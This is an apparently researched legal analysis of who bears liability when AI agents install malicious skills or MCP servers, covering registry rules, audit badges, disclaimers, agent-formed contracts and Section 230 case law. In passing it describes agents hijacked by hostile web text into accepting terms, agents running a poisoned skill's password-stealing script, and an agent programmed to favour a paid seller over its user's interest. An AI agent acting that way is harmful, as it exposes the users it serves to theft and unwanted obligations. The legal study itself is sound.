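All this is honest, and reasonable for a community project with few moderators. It fits less well with the Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, which states the aim of letting people discover, evaluate and install servers "with confidence". An injured user's lawyer would quote the charter against the maintainers, whose own lawyer would rely on the terms.

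### ClawHub's rules

ClawHub's *Acceptable Usage* forbids much more, including disguised install commands, undeclared demands for passwords or keys, and tools that spend money without clear human approval. Publishers may not inflate their download counts or republish someone else's skill without permission. Staff can act on automated checks and user reports, and do not promise to warn a publisher first in cases of obvious abuse.

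| Problem with a listed tool | Official MCP Registry | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Removes it | May block installs, remove it and ban the publisher |
| Security flaw in the tool's own code | Leaves it listed | Refers the report to the publisher |
| The same tool listed many times | Removes it as spam | Forbids it |
| Undeclared need for passwords or keys | No specific rule | Forbids it |
| Lawful adult content | Leaves it listed | Forbids explicit sexual content |

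The firm's skill would have broken ClawHub's rules as soon as the update arrived. But ClawHub says only that it "may" use its enforcement powers, so a user has little basis in the rules for claiming that it promised to use them.

### Scores and badges

Several directories also rate the tools they list. ClawHub's *Security Audits* describes a system that combines outside scanners with ClawHub's own analysis. Each release gets an audit status, such as Pass or Review, and a separate risk level. ClawHub calls the audits "strong safety signals" but "not a guarantee", and adds that a Pass does not replace the user's own judgment.

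The labels are easy to misread. The risk level measures how much power a release has when used as intended, so a low rating does not rule out deceptive code. ClawHub also leaves low-confidence findings out of its public summary to keep the page focused. This is sensible, but users who read only the summary will miss any of those findings that later prove correct.

Stacklok's *Registry criteria* separates "Verified" MCP servers from "Experimental/Community" ones, using thresholds that include GitHub stars and the number of maintainers. Those are signs of a healthy project but a poor guide to its next update. Stacklok accepts licences including MIT and Apache 2.0, so a server can be "Verified" even though its author offers no warranty. CraftedTrust's *Terms of Service* (2026) covers public trust scores for MCP servers as well as assisted review and certification for their publishers, so the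 same company grades servers and has their publishers as clients.

Operators argue that no scan can prove a tool safe, and that they would publish no scores if each one were a guarantee. This is a persuasive defence of a "no guarantee" clause, which an operator can include while still taking care over the score. It would be much harder to defend a clause telling people not to rely on a score at all, because people have no other use for one. American tort law can make a business liable for carelessly giving false information to people who justifiably rely on it in their own dealings. A disclaimer makes that reliance harder to justify, but a prominent green badge has the opposite effect.

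### When someone reports a weakness

ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs people who find a security flaw in a third-party skill's code to report it to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub "does not maintain or patch" that code. The MCP Registry's moderation policy would leave a server with a security flaw listed, and the registry's terms would leave each user to evaluate it. If the publisher doesn't fix the flaw, users have to deal with the risk themselves.

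The operators have a good case, because they did not write the code and often cannot change it. Usually only the publisher can fix a flaw quickly. Nearly all software has flaws, many of them minor, so a registry that removed every flawed tool would have few left.

Users may be relying on a publisher who is anonymous or has lost interest. Most users will never hear of the report, and without it, an instruction to evaluate each server is not much help. As of May 2026, even a conscientious author could not delete or unpublish a server's listing, because the Model Context Protocol project did not allow it.

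Registry operators have options between removing a tool and leaving it alone. When a scanner made by Tencent proved unable to inspect compiled Python files, ClawHub rejected any skill that contained them until Tencent fixed the scanner. ClawHub had written neither the scanner nor the skills, but it did not ask users to check those files themselves. A registry could respond similarly to a serious unfixed flaw in a listed tool by putting a notice on the listing or pausing new installs. Either step would take far less work than repairing the code.

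## When disclaimers fail

A court will enforce a disclaimer only if the claimant agreed to it, its wording covers the loss, and no statute or rule of public policy forbids it. A disclaimer usually does not bind someone who was not a party to the contract.

### Clicking, signing up and merely visiting

American courts sort online contracts by how the user accepts them, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* lists four types in California. A clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press "I agree", and a scrollwrap also makes them scroll through the text. A sign-in-wrap states on the sign-up screen that creating an account means accepting the linked terms. A browsewrap treats use of the site as acceptance. Courts nearly always enforce clickwraps and scrollwraps, but they seldom enforce a browsewrap unless the user knew about the terms.

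Sign-in-wraps cause most of the trouble because small design details can decide the case. In *Skaggs v. X.ai* (August 2026), a user claimed that the chatbot Grok had disclosed private information, and the company tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. The judge thought that someone who opened an account and used it for months should have expected terms to apply, but found no contract because the notice was in small, muted type at the bottom of the sign-up screen, below a line meant for existing users. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* notes that placing the notice above the sign-up buttons would have avoided one of these problems.

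In October, a second California judge reached the same result in *Rose v. SpaceXAI*. That month a New York judge enforced similar terms in *Chen v. X Corp.*, where the link to them was near the sign-up button and the user had also clicked "Got It" on a notice of new terms. Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, doubts that "Got It" means "I agree" and notes that Chen had no lawyer.

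The same test applies in data-breach suits. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to send such a suit against the loan site LendingTree to arbitration because of how LendingTree's websites presented their terms. If an agent vendor's sign-up page failed the same way, the vendor would lose its disclaimer, liability cap, class-action waiver and indemnity. The user would also lose the vendor's contractual promises, but could still sue for negligence.

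The ten-person firm probably can't use this argument against its vendor, because someone buying a business plan has usually ticked a box or signed an order. The argument is stronger against the skill's author, because nobody at the firm clicked anything to accept the MIT licence, which arrived as a file in the skill's folder. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded a free program from a page that mentioned the licence only further down, out of sight. The court held that they had not agreed to the licence, and Docusign's *eSignatures and Transactions in the U.S* still cites the decision.

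The author could reply that the firm needed the licence to copy the skill lawfully, and cannot take the permission without the disclaimer. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) gives this argument some support, because a federal appeals court held that an author could enforce an open-source licence's conditions through copyright law. But the MIT licence's only condition is that copies include the notices. A user who has met that condition does not infringe copyright by suing for negligence, so the author still has to show that the user agreed to the disclaimer.

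In *Trimble v. Entrata* (August 2026), a divided appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause even though tenants had ticked a box before paying rent online. The company could rewrite its terms at any time without notice, so under Maryland law its own promise to arbitrate was worthless. Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms.

### When the agent does the accepting

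Two American statutes deal with contracts that software makes. Every state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Massachusetts followed the model closely, as its legislature's *Section 14* shows. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects such contracts if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

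These rules defeat the objection that no human meant to agree, but they do not make every term binding, because section 14 leaves the content of the contract to ordinary law. Courts will still ask whether the other side presented its terms reasonably, as FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues. Several sets of terms may also compete in one transaction. If the firm's agent finds and installs a skill, the vendor's terms, the registry's terms and the author's licence could all be relevant.

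Suppose the firm told its agent to find something that matches invoices to payments, and the agent picked the skill. A court would probably attribute the installation to the firm, which chose the agent and gave it access. Under UETA's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

Notice is harder to establish because an agent may never open the licence file. It usually loads only the skill's description and instructions, so the author could be relying on a document that neither the firm nor its software had read. The author's case would be much stronger if the agent had to send a command accepting the terms before the download began. Judges developed the rules on font size and colour contrast for human readers, and these features don't affect whether a program can read the terms.

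The comments also assume that the intention to contract comes from the "programing and use" of the machine. With a commercial agent, the vendor does most of the programming and the customer uses it, so the two may want different things. Proskauer gives the example of a developer programming its agent to favour a preferred seller over better value for the user. It doubts that a small conflict would shift liability to the developer, but thinks a larger one could raise harder questions.

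E-SIGN does not define "attributable". TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, a vendor's newsletter, reports that an early memorandum to UETA's drafters proposed defences for malfunction, hijacking and unpredictable operation. The final act leaves attribution mostly to general law. A firm whose agent accepted an indemnity because of hostile text on a web page could therefore contest the indemnity, but would have no settled rule to rely on.

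The nearest precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court held traders to cryptocurrency sales that their programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The judges asked what the programmer knew to decide whether anyone had exploited a mistake, but they limited this reasoning to programs that always do the same thing with the same input. It is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer specified the agent's choices.

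Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, argues that an AI agent is a tool and not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, largely agrees. On this view, a user can't escape a contract by claiming that the software exceeded its authority, as an employer sometimes can with a human agent. But the user also avoids the rule that treats an employer as knowing what its agent knows. If that rule applied, the user might be taken to know of every warning the software had read on a registry page.

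The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in August 2026, when it lifted an order Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that, on the facts before the court, the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. The case concerned a hacking statute, so it only indirectly supports holding users to contracts.

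UETA gives people little help when their own agents make mistakes. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's software, if that software offered no chance to correct it. When the user's own agent makes the error, ordinary rules on mistake usually apply, which are less generous. *Anumati* (2026), a technical paper on consent between agents, adds that an agent may keep calling a service after its terms have changed, increasing its user's exposure without anyone noticing.

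### Whether the wording covers the loss

Courts tend to read unclear disclaimers against the party that drafted them. In New York, a disclaimer generally covers negligence only if it makes that unmistakable. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), a student injured at a parachuting school had signed away all claims, but the release did not mention negligence, so the school could not rely on it. Apache 2.0 mentions negligence, while MIT refers only to "tort", so a developer who releases a tool under Apache 2.0 is in a slightly safer position. Judges are less strict when both sides are businesses.

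Even if the firm could trace its loss to a missing permission prompt in the vendor's own product, the ban on claims for indirect loss might defeat its claim. Courts generally ask whether a loss follows naturally from the breach or depends on the claimant's special circumstances. The vendor would argue that the $60,000 theft was an indirect result of the missing prompt, and the firm would reply that the prompt's whole purpose was to prevent unapproved access. If the vendor won, the firm would not recover even the $3,000 available under the cap, unless one of the contract's exceptions applied.

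### What American law will not let a clause exclude

For sales of goods, section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires a written disclaimer of merchantability to mention merchantability and be conspicuous, which helps explain the capital letters in the MIT licence. Phrases such as "as is" also normally remove the implied warranties. They do not cancel a specific promise, so a seller who advertised that a tool never sends data off the computer could not rely on "as is" to withdraw that promise.

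Section 2-719 lets the parties limit remedies, for example to repair or a refund. If the limited remedy fails of its "essential purpose", the buyer can use the code's other remedies. A promise to repair the permission prompt would do little for a firm that had already lost its money. Courts disagree on whether a separate ban on consequential damages then fails too. The section allows such bans unless they are unconscionable. A ban is presumptively unconscionable when consumer goods injure a person, but not when the loss is commercial.

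The firm would struggle to use any of this. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court classed software as goods, partly because the program was on a disk that someone could move and sell. That reasoning fits downloads and online subscriptions less well, and courts often treat subscriptions as services. Free software is also harder to cover because the Uniform Commercial Code defines a sale as the passing of title "for a price", and the firm paid the author nothing and received a licence, not title. Some judges apply the code's Article 2 rules to transactions that resemble sales, but the case for doing so is weak when the software is a gift from a stranger.

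A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. It usually looks for both an unfair process, such as a standard form that the weaker side could not negotiate, and unfairly one-sided terms. California courts require less evidence of one when there is more of the other. A $100 cap on claims by a user who paid nothing may well be enforced, but the one-sided cap and indemnity in OpenAI's terms for app authors look more vulnerable.

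Businesses rarely persuade courts that a contract term is unconscionable, though small ones sometimes do. In *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California court refused to enforce a warranty disclaimer and a ban on consequential damages against a farming company that had bought tomato-processing equipment. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), federal arbitration law also protects many class-action waivers. But in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce one scheme for handling mass claims, partly because rulings in a few test cases could bind people who had taken no part in them. OpenAI's terms also group mass claims into batches, but the process they describe does not bind non-participants in this way.

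Public policy sets a firmer limit. Under *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company in New York cannot use a contract to escape damages for gross negligence or reduce them to a nominal sum. California's Civil Code bars people from contracting out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court applied that rule to damages caps, but parties can still cap liability for a simple breach of contract.

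OpenAI's business contract already exempts gross negligence from its liability cap, so these rules matter more under the individual terms. If a vendor kept delivering an update for a week after receiving several reports that it was stealing passwords, a court that found this grossly negligent might not enforce the $300 cap on an employee's individual account.

Whether the disclaimer protects the author depends on who wrote the malicious update. If the author did, American courts are unlikely to let the MIT licence excuse deliberate theft. If a thief took over the author's account, the author may have been only careless, and the disclaimer could matter a great deal. In either case, the author has only $5,000 to pay any damages.

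### A duty to disclose known defects

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, proposed a further limit in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010). A supplier that receives payment for software would promise that the software contains no material hidden defects that the supplier knew about at the time of transfer. The supplier could not disclaim this promise, but could avoid breaking it by disclosing the defect.

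Microsoft and the Linux Foundation opposed the proposed duty. Large programs ship with long lists of known bugs, and suppliers feared lawsuits over which of these were material and hidden. The drafters saw the duty as close to existing law on fraudulent concealment. It covers only defects the supplier actually knows about. A supplier that failed to test its product would therefore not breach it, which can reward companies for testing less.

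The free skill's author would owe nothing under the principle because they received no payment. An agent vendor that sold subscriptions while knowing that its permission prompt sometimes failed might be liable. But the principles are recommendations to courts and, unlike most of the commercial code, have not become binding law.

### Consumer contracts in the European Union

The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers standard terms between traders and consumers. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the trader fails to perform, or that bind consumers to terms they had no real chance to read. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force.

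The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term in a consumer contract into a milder one. A court that found a €100 liability cap unfair, for example, could not replace it with a €1,000 cap. This makes overreaching terms riskier for vendors than they are in the United States, where a court may sometimes narrow a clause instead.

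The Digital Content Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards for digital products that traders supply to consumers. It applies when the consumer pays money and often when they provide personal data instead. The product must have the qualities that people can reasonably expect, including security, and the trader must supply necessary security updates. The trader can lower this standard only by telling the consumer about the particular shortcoming and getting their express and separate acceptance, so a general "as is" clause is not enough. The remedies are repair, a price reduction or ending the contract, while national law governs damages.

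The directive does not cover software under a free and open-source licence if the consumer pays no price and the trader uses any personal data only to improve that software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a skill but uses its users' personal data for marketing therefore loses the exception. The directive applies only to traders, so it normally does not cover volunteers.

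On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. When first using the software, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. Legal 500 reports that, under the recitals, consumers would keep their rights even if they gave the agent full autonomy. If the provider was paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer had chosen. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

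None of these consumer rules protects the ten-person firm. The EU's Data Act gives businesses some protection against unfair standard terms on data access and use, but most limits on liability between businesses depend on national law.

### Gifts and open-source licences in Germany

German law gives the firm more protection. Suppliers cannot use standard terms to exclude liability for intentional or grossly negligent conduct, and German courts apply much the same limit when the customer is a business. The courts also refuse to narrow an overbroad clause to make it lawful. The MIT licence's exclusion of all liability is therefore probably void in Germany when the licence forms part of a contract. The Apache licence's exception for "applicable law" may not save its own exclusion, since German courts often reject such wording as too vague.

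If the disclaimer fails, the author falls back on the Civil Code, which limits the liability of people who give things away. A donor is liable only for intent and gross negligence, and for a defect in the gift only if the donor fraudulently concealed it. In a 1984 case about free potato pulp for cattle feed, the Federal Court of Justice extended this lighter liability to duties of care connected with the gift.

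Lawyers dispute whether an open-source licence is a gift, because the author gives up nothing by letting someone make another copy. It can instead be compared to a free loan, but the civil code limits liability to intent and gross negligence in both cases. So even if the disclaimer fails, a volunteer who was merely careless owes nothing, while one who left a publishing password on a public page might be liable for gross negligence. A company that supplies the skill as part of a paid product is unlikely to get the donor's protection.

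A choice-of-law clause can take these advantages away from a business. A German firm that accepts California law in a vendor's terms, for example, usually loses the mandatory protection of German law. Consumers in the EU generally keep the mandatory protection of their home country whatever law the contract names, if the trader directs its business to that country.

### The United Kingdom

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, and traders cannot exclude these duties. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. Lawyers generally read this rule as covering free downloads too, as long as there is a contract.

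A separate fairness test applies to both consumer terms and consumer notices, so a business that runs a registry cannot avoid it by putting its disclaimer in a warning instead of its terms. For business customers, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable.

| Place | Consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unconscionability, plus stronger warranty rules in some states | Unconscionability rarely works, but limits on excusing gross negligence and fraud often apply |
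| European Union | Unfair standard terms do not bind | Mostly national law, with strong protection in Germany |
| United Kingdom | Fairness test, and fixed quality rights for paid digital content | Reasonableness test for many exclusions |

The UK has no equivalent of UETA's section 14. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) notes that an AI system may accept a provider's terms without asking its user for explicit consent. English courts would have to decide from general contract principles whether that binds the user.

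### The people who never agreed

The client never agreed to any disclaimer or cap from the vendor, the registry or the author, so none of them binds it. But if the client sues under the firm's contract with the vendor, it will usually have to accept that contract's limits too. A negligence claim avoids this problem, but courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The client did agree to its own contract with the firm, so any cap in that contract could protect the firm.

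The employee is in a similar position. Someone who clicks "I agree" for an employer binds the employer, so the vendor's business terms should not stop the employee from suing over the lost photos. But the employee has no contract with the vendor or the author, so most consumer law does not apply and the employee would have to rely on negligence. Under the UK act, by contrast, someone who lost photos after installing a trader's app at home could claim from the trader. If the employee had used an individual account, its terms would apply, but consumer protections might apply too.

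### Clauses that work without a court

A void clause can still save a company money if the injured person believes it is valid. No study seems to have tested this among users of AI tools, but there is good evidence from other contracts. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses survey data on about 11,500 American workers, some of whose contracts banned them from joining a competitor. These bans were correlated with lower job mobility even in states that do not enforce them, and workers in those states often gave the ban as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. The bans may not have caused the lower mobility, since firms that use them may differ in other ways.

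*The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin, 2019) found that tenants tended to assume the terms of their lease were binding, and gave up valid claims as a result. An employee who reads that they are "solely responsible" for what an agent does may well do the same. The effect should be weaker for a firm with a lawyer and a $60,000 loss than for an individual who has lost $300.

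Courts usually just ignore an unenforceable clause, so a company has little reason to remove it. Some places also penalize the company. New Jersey lets consumers claim at least $100 when a contract or notice violates a clearly established legal right. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law, including the rules on unfair terms.

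## Section 230 and tool registries in the United States

A registry's disclaimer does not bind the firm's client, who never agreed to it, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may still defeat the client's claim. The statute, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for what other people publish through them. It probably gives a registry of free tools more protection than its entire terms of service.

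Under section 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an interactive computer service "shall be treated as the ..." of material "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material.

Courts apply a three-part test for Section 230 immunity, set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must rest on information that someone else provided, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

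A skill registry easily qualifies as an "interactive computer service" under section 230, because it is a website that many people use at once. The skill usually counts as information provided by someone else, because its author wrote it. Most disputes are about whether the claim treats the registry as a publisher. Section 230 does not protect the author, since the skill is the author's own information. The statute also does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so a programmer whose code turns up in someone else's skill can still sue the registry for copyright infringement.

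### A skill as text and as software

Section 230 does not define "information", and the Second Circuit has not decided whether the word covers software. The court notes that two other federal appeals courts have concluded that it does. In *Green v. AOL* (2003), the Third Circuit protected AOL from liability after one user posted a hacker's disruptive program in a chatroom and another downloaded it by accident. In *Hadona Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit took the same view of a malicious phone app.

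A skill looks like an easier case than either because much of it is ordinary English, but it directs an agent, so it works more like a machine part than an article. Florida and 16 other states made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in a case about illegal images on X. According to MLex's *Florida, other states ask US Supreme Court to rein in Section 230* (2026), they argued that the images were contraband, not mere information, and that section 230 should not stop states from regulating dangerous products. The court declined to hear the case in May 2026, which leaves the argument open.

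A claimant may do better by accepting that the skill is information and suing over something the registry did other than publish it. With a physical product, the sale is easy to separate from the publishing. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), the Fourth Circuit held that section 230 was no defence to a claim over a headlamp that had started a fire, because the claim concerned the sale of the lamp and not the web page advertising it. Amazon still won, because it was not the seller under Maryland law. But a registry delivers a skill by publishing it, so a claim that it supplied a defective product is hard to separate from a claim that it published a harmful file.

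### The fake wallet in Apple's store

*Diep v. Apple* is the closest case to a poisoned skill. The plaintiffs said that Toast Plus, an app in Apple's App Store, was a fake built to steal cryptocurrency. Hadona Diep downloaded it in March 2021 and typed in a private key, according to the Northern District of California's *Diep et al v. Apple, Inc* (2022). Diep lost about $5,000 and a second user, Ryumei Nagao, lost about $500,000, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230* (2024). They brought ten claims against Apple.

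| Claim | Result on appeal |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Section 230 bars it |
| Federal computer fraud and electronic privacy laws (two claims) | Section 230 bars them |
| Maryland wiretapping law (two claims) | Section 230 bars them |
| California and Maryland data-security laws (two claims) | Section 230 bars them as the plaintiffs had argued them |
| California and Maryland consumer protection laws (three claims) | Section 230 does not bar them, and the plaintiffs may try again |

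The negligence, computer fraud, privacy and wiretapping claims were all based on Apple authorising the app, monitoring it badly or failing to remove it. The Ninth Circuit called these "quintessential" publication decisions. On the data-security claims, it did not decide whether a duty to maintain reasonable security always amounts to a duty to monitor other people's content. These plaintiffs lost because they had not described any injury independent of Apple's role in monitoring and publishing apps.

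The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but its reasoning would still be a serious problem for the ten-person firm. If the firm sued a registry in negligence for listing the skill that cost it $60,000, the registry would argue that listing a skill is the same kind of decision as listing an app. Apple kept the protection even though it reviews apps before listing them, and a registry that reviews nothing gets the same protection.

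### Payments and product design

Since *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit has examined the legal duty behind each claim in two steps. It first asks whether the duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher or from something separate, such as a contract. It then asks whether the duty would force the defendant to monitor other people's content.

A case about "social casino" apps is testing both steps. Players of these apps buy virtual chips that they can never cash out, and Apple, Google and Meta process the payments and keep 30%. One player estimates spending $220,000. The players say the apps are illegal gambling. In 2022 the trial judge held that section 230 protected the companies for promoting the apps and helping their developers, but not for processing the payments. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the first appeal in 2024 because the judge had ruled on legal theories instead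 of specific claims.

The judge reached the same result on payments in the Northern District of California's *In Re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025). He reasoned that processing a payment is not publishing, because the same duty would apply to PayPal, which publishes nothing. When the companies replied that they could not refuse casino payments without checking which apps were casinos, he answered that they could stop processing payments altogether, even if that cost them millions or billions of dollars. He dismissed the California claims and some others on state-law grounds.

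Meta (2026) argues in its opening brief that this reasoning has no limit, because Audible, Substack and Spotify all charge for other people's content and any of them could avoid monitoring it by closing down. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that supports the players, responds that the companies are acting as marketplaces and profiting from illegal products. The Ninth Circuit agreed in December 2025 to hear the appeal. The case history in EPIC's *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation* lists briefs up to July 2026 and no decision.

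A win for the players would do little to help the ten-person firm, because registries of free skills don't process payments. But it could matter to an agent vendor that takes a commission on purchases made through apps in its directory.

Claims about product design are more promising. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a crash that killed three young men, whose car had reached 123 miles per hour before it hit a tree. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents alleged that Snap had designed a product that encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap could have fixed the design without changing or monitoring anything its users posted.

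In later cases against the dating app Grindr and the anonymous messaging app Yolo, the Ninth Circuit declined to apply the exception to design claims that really challenged how the apps published users' messages. The firm's complaint against its agent vendor is closer to *Lemmon*, because the vendor could have required fresh consent whenever an update requested new passwords, without having to read any skills. The same complaint against a registry is harder to classify, because how a registry distributes updates is part of how it publishes.

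Two 2025 rulings on Airbnb show how much the wording of a duty matters. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* reports that a judge upheld a New Orleans rule that stopped Airbnb from collecting booking fees for unlicensed rentals, because Airbnb could still list them. A Nevada judge sided with Airbnb against a county rule that required it to verify, monitor and deactivate listings. A state that wanted registries to screen tools would have more success if it attached the duty to a transaction, but a free registry has no transactions.

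### Helping to create the harm

A service loses section 230 protection for content that it helped to create. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to answer questions about characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation, which allegedly made the resulting profiles discriminatory. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 did not protect these questions, because by asking them the site had materially contributed to what was unlawful. *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that section 230 did protect the site's open box for additional comments, which gave users no guidance on what to write.

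A registry that requires every author to give a name, a description and a licence is like the open comments box in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, for which the Ninth Circuit held the site immune under Section 230. If the registry's publishing template required authors to collect data that the law forbids them to collect, it would be more like the site's compulsory questions, which the court held were not protected.

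*EZ Lynk* applied the test to a service that closely resembles a tool registry. The company sold a device that plugs into a car, and it offered an online store of third-party software called tunes. Many were "delete tunes", which switch off a vehicle's emissions controls. The US government sued under the Clean Air Act, and a trial judge dismissed the case under section 230 because other people had written the tunes.

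The Second Circuit reversed. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with two makers of delete tunes before launch, that one of them helped run its online support group, and that EZ Lynk's staff had helped drivers trying to remove emissions controls. If true, these allegations made the company more than a neutral intermediary. The ruling only allowed the case to continue and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

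Goldman objects that every app store publishes technical specifications and works with developers to make their apps compatible, so the ruling's reasoning could apply to all of them. The law firm Proskauer also expects the ruling to have implications for app stores and marketplaces. The danger to an ordinary registry is probably smaller than Goldman fears, because EZ Lynk allegedly knew what delete tunes were for and courted the people who made them, while a registry that lists a password stealer has usually been deceived. The ruling would be more troubling for a registry that helped an author refine a skill that was obviously meant for unlawful use.

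### Listing, hosting and choosing a tool

The official MCP Registry has a strong defence under section 230, because other people write both the descriptions it publishes and the code those descriptions point to. Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so a marketplace that republishes the registry's data can also rely on this defence.

ClawHub stores the skills themselves, which *Diep* suggests makes no difference. But it also publishes audit results and summaries, which are its own statements. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* (2022), the Fourth Circuit refused to protect a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly made them inaccurate. If a registry published a summary describing a skill as only reading files, when the skill also sends them to a stranger, the registry would be responsible for that summary even though someone else wrote the skill.

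An agent that finds a tool by itself goes further, because it chooses the tool and then runs it, and the choice resembles a recommendation. The Second and Ninth Circuits have protected algorithms that recommend other people's posts. The Third Circuit disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to a child. Drawing on a Supreme Court decision about free speech, the court reasoned that if a platform's selection of content is its own expression, the platform can't also say that the content is purely someone else's. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* reports that some Ninth Circuit judges now share this view. Plaintiffs could easily make the same argument about an agent that picks one skill out of a million for a particular user.

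Running the tool is even further from publishing. When an agent executes a harmful script inside a firm's bank session, the vendor's software carries out the harmful act rather than showing content to a reader. The vendor would reply that a third party wrote the script and that the user requested the task. No court appears to have decided such a case, but judges who apply *Lemmon* would have good reason to treat it as a claim about the agent's design.

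### When the AI writes the words

Courts have not settled whether section 230 covers text that an AI system generates. The argument against coverage is that the company's model writes the text, so the company is responsible at least "in part" for creating it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI. According to Villanueva, section 230 protects X when it hosts a fake war video, but may not protect X when its chatbot Grok tells users that the video is real.

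One argument for Section 230 protection is that a model works from its user's prompt and from material other people wrote. When it only retrieves or restates that material, it resembles a search engine, and courts have long protected search engines. This argument is much weaker when the answer contains a false statement that appears in none of the sources.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes how trial courts have divided. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), a judge held that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases about advertisements on Meta's services, judges held that using AI to improve the ads might fall outside that protection, depending on the facts.

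Two rulings by California federal judges, reported in March 2026, suggest that claimants have to allege that a platform helped to create the harmful content. Both suits concerned scam investment ads on Meta's services. One survived because the investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The other failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that Meta had helped to create the ads, as *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports.

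This matters for tools because agents now write skills as well as load them. If a vendor's model turned a one-line request into a skill with a dangerous script, the vendor could hardly claim the skill was entirely someone else's work. The claimant would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong, because losing section 230 protection does not in itself make a company liable.

### A registry's own promises

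Apple told customers that the App Store was "a safe and trusted place". In *Diep*, the Ninth Circuit held that section 230 did not bar the consumer protection claims because they concerned Apple's own statements about the store and its review process. The disclaimer in Apple's terms did not defeat the claims either, because California and Maryland law do not let a company disclaim liability for its own misleading or fraudulent statements. But the plaintiffs had to amend their complaint because they had not explained why the statements would mislead a reasonable consumer or why it was reasonable to rely on them.

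Section 230 can also leave a platform liable for breaking a promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but nothing happened for about two months. Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had carelessly handled the removal, but not a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise, because that duty came from the promise, even though keeping it meant removing content.

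A registry's promise to scan every skill is less certain to be enforceable, because the registry can keep it only by monitoring other people's content. The Northern District of California notes that Ninth Circuit decisions appear to bar a claim if either the duty comes from publishing or it requires monitoring. The judge who wrote *Calise* reads that decision as barring any duty to monitor, whatever its origin. EPIC argues in the casino appeal that section 230 should apply only when both conditions are met. A user could enforce the promise to scan on EPIC's reading, but perhaps not if either condition is enough.

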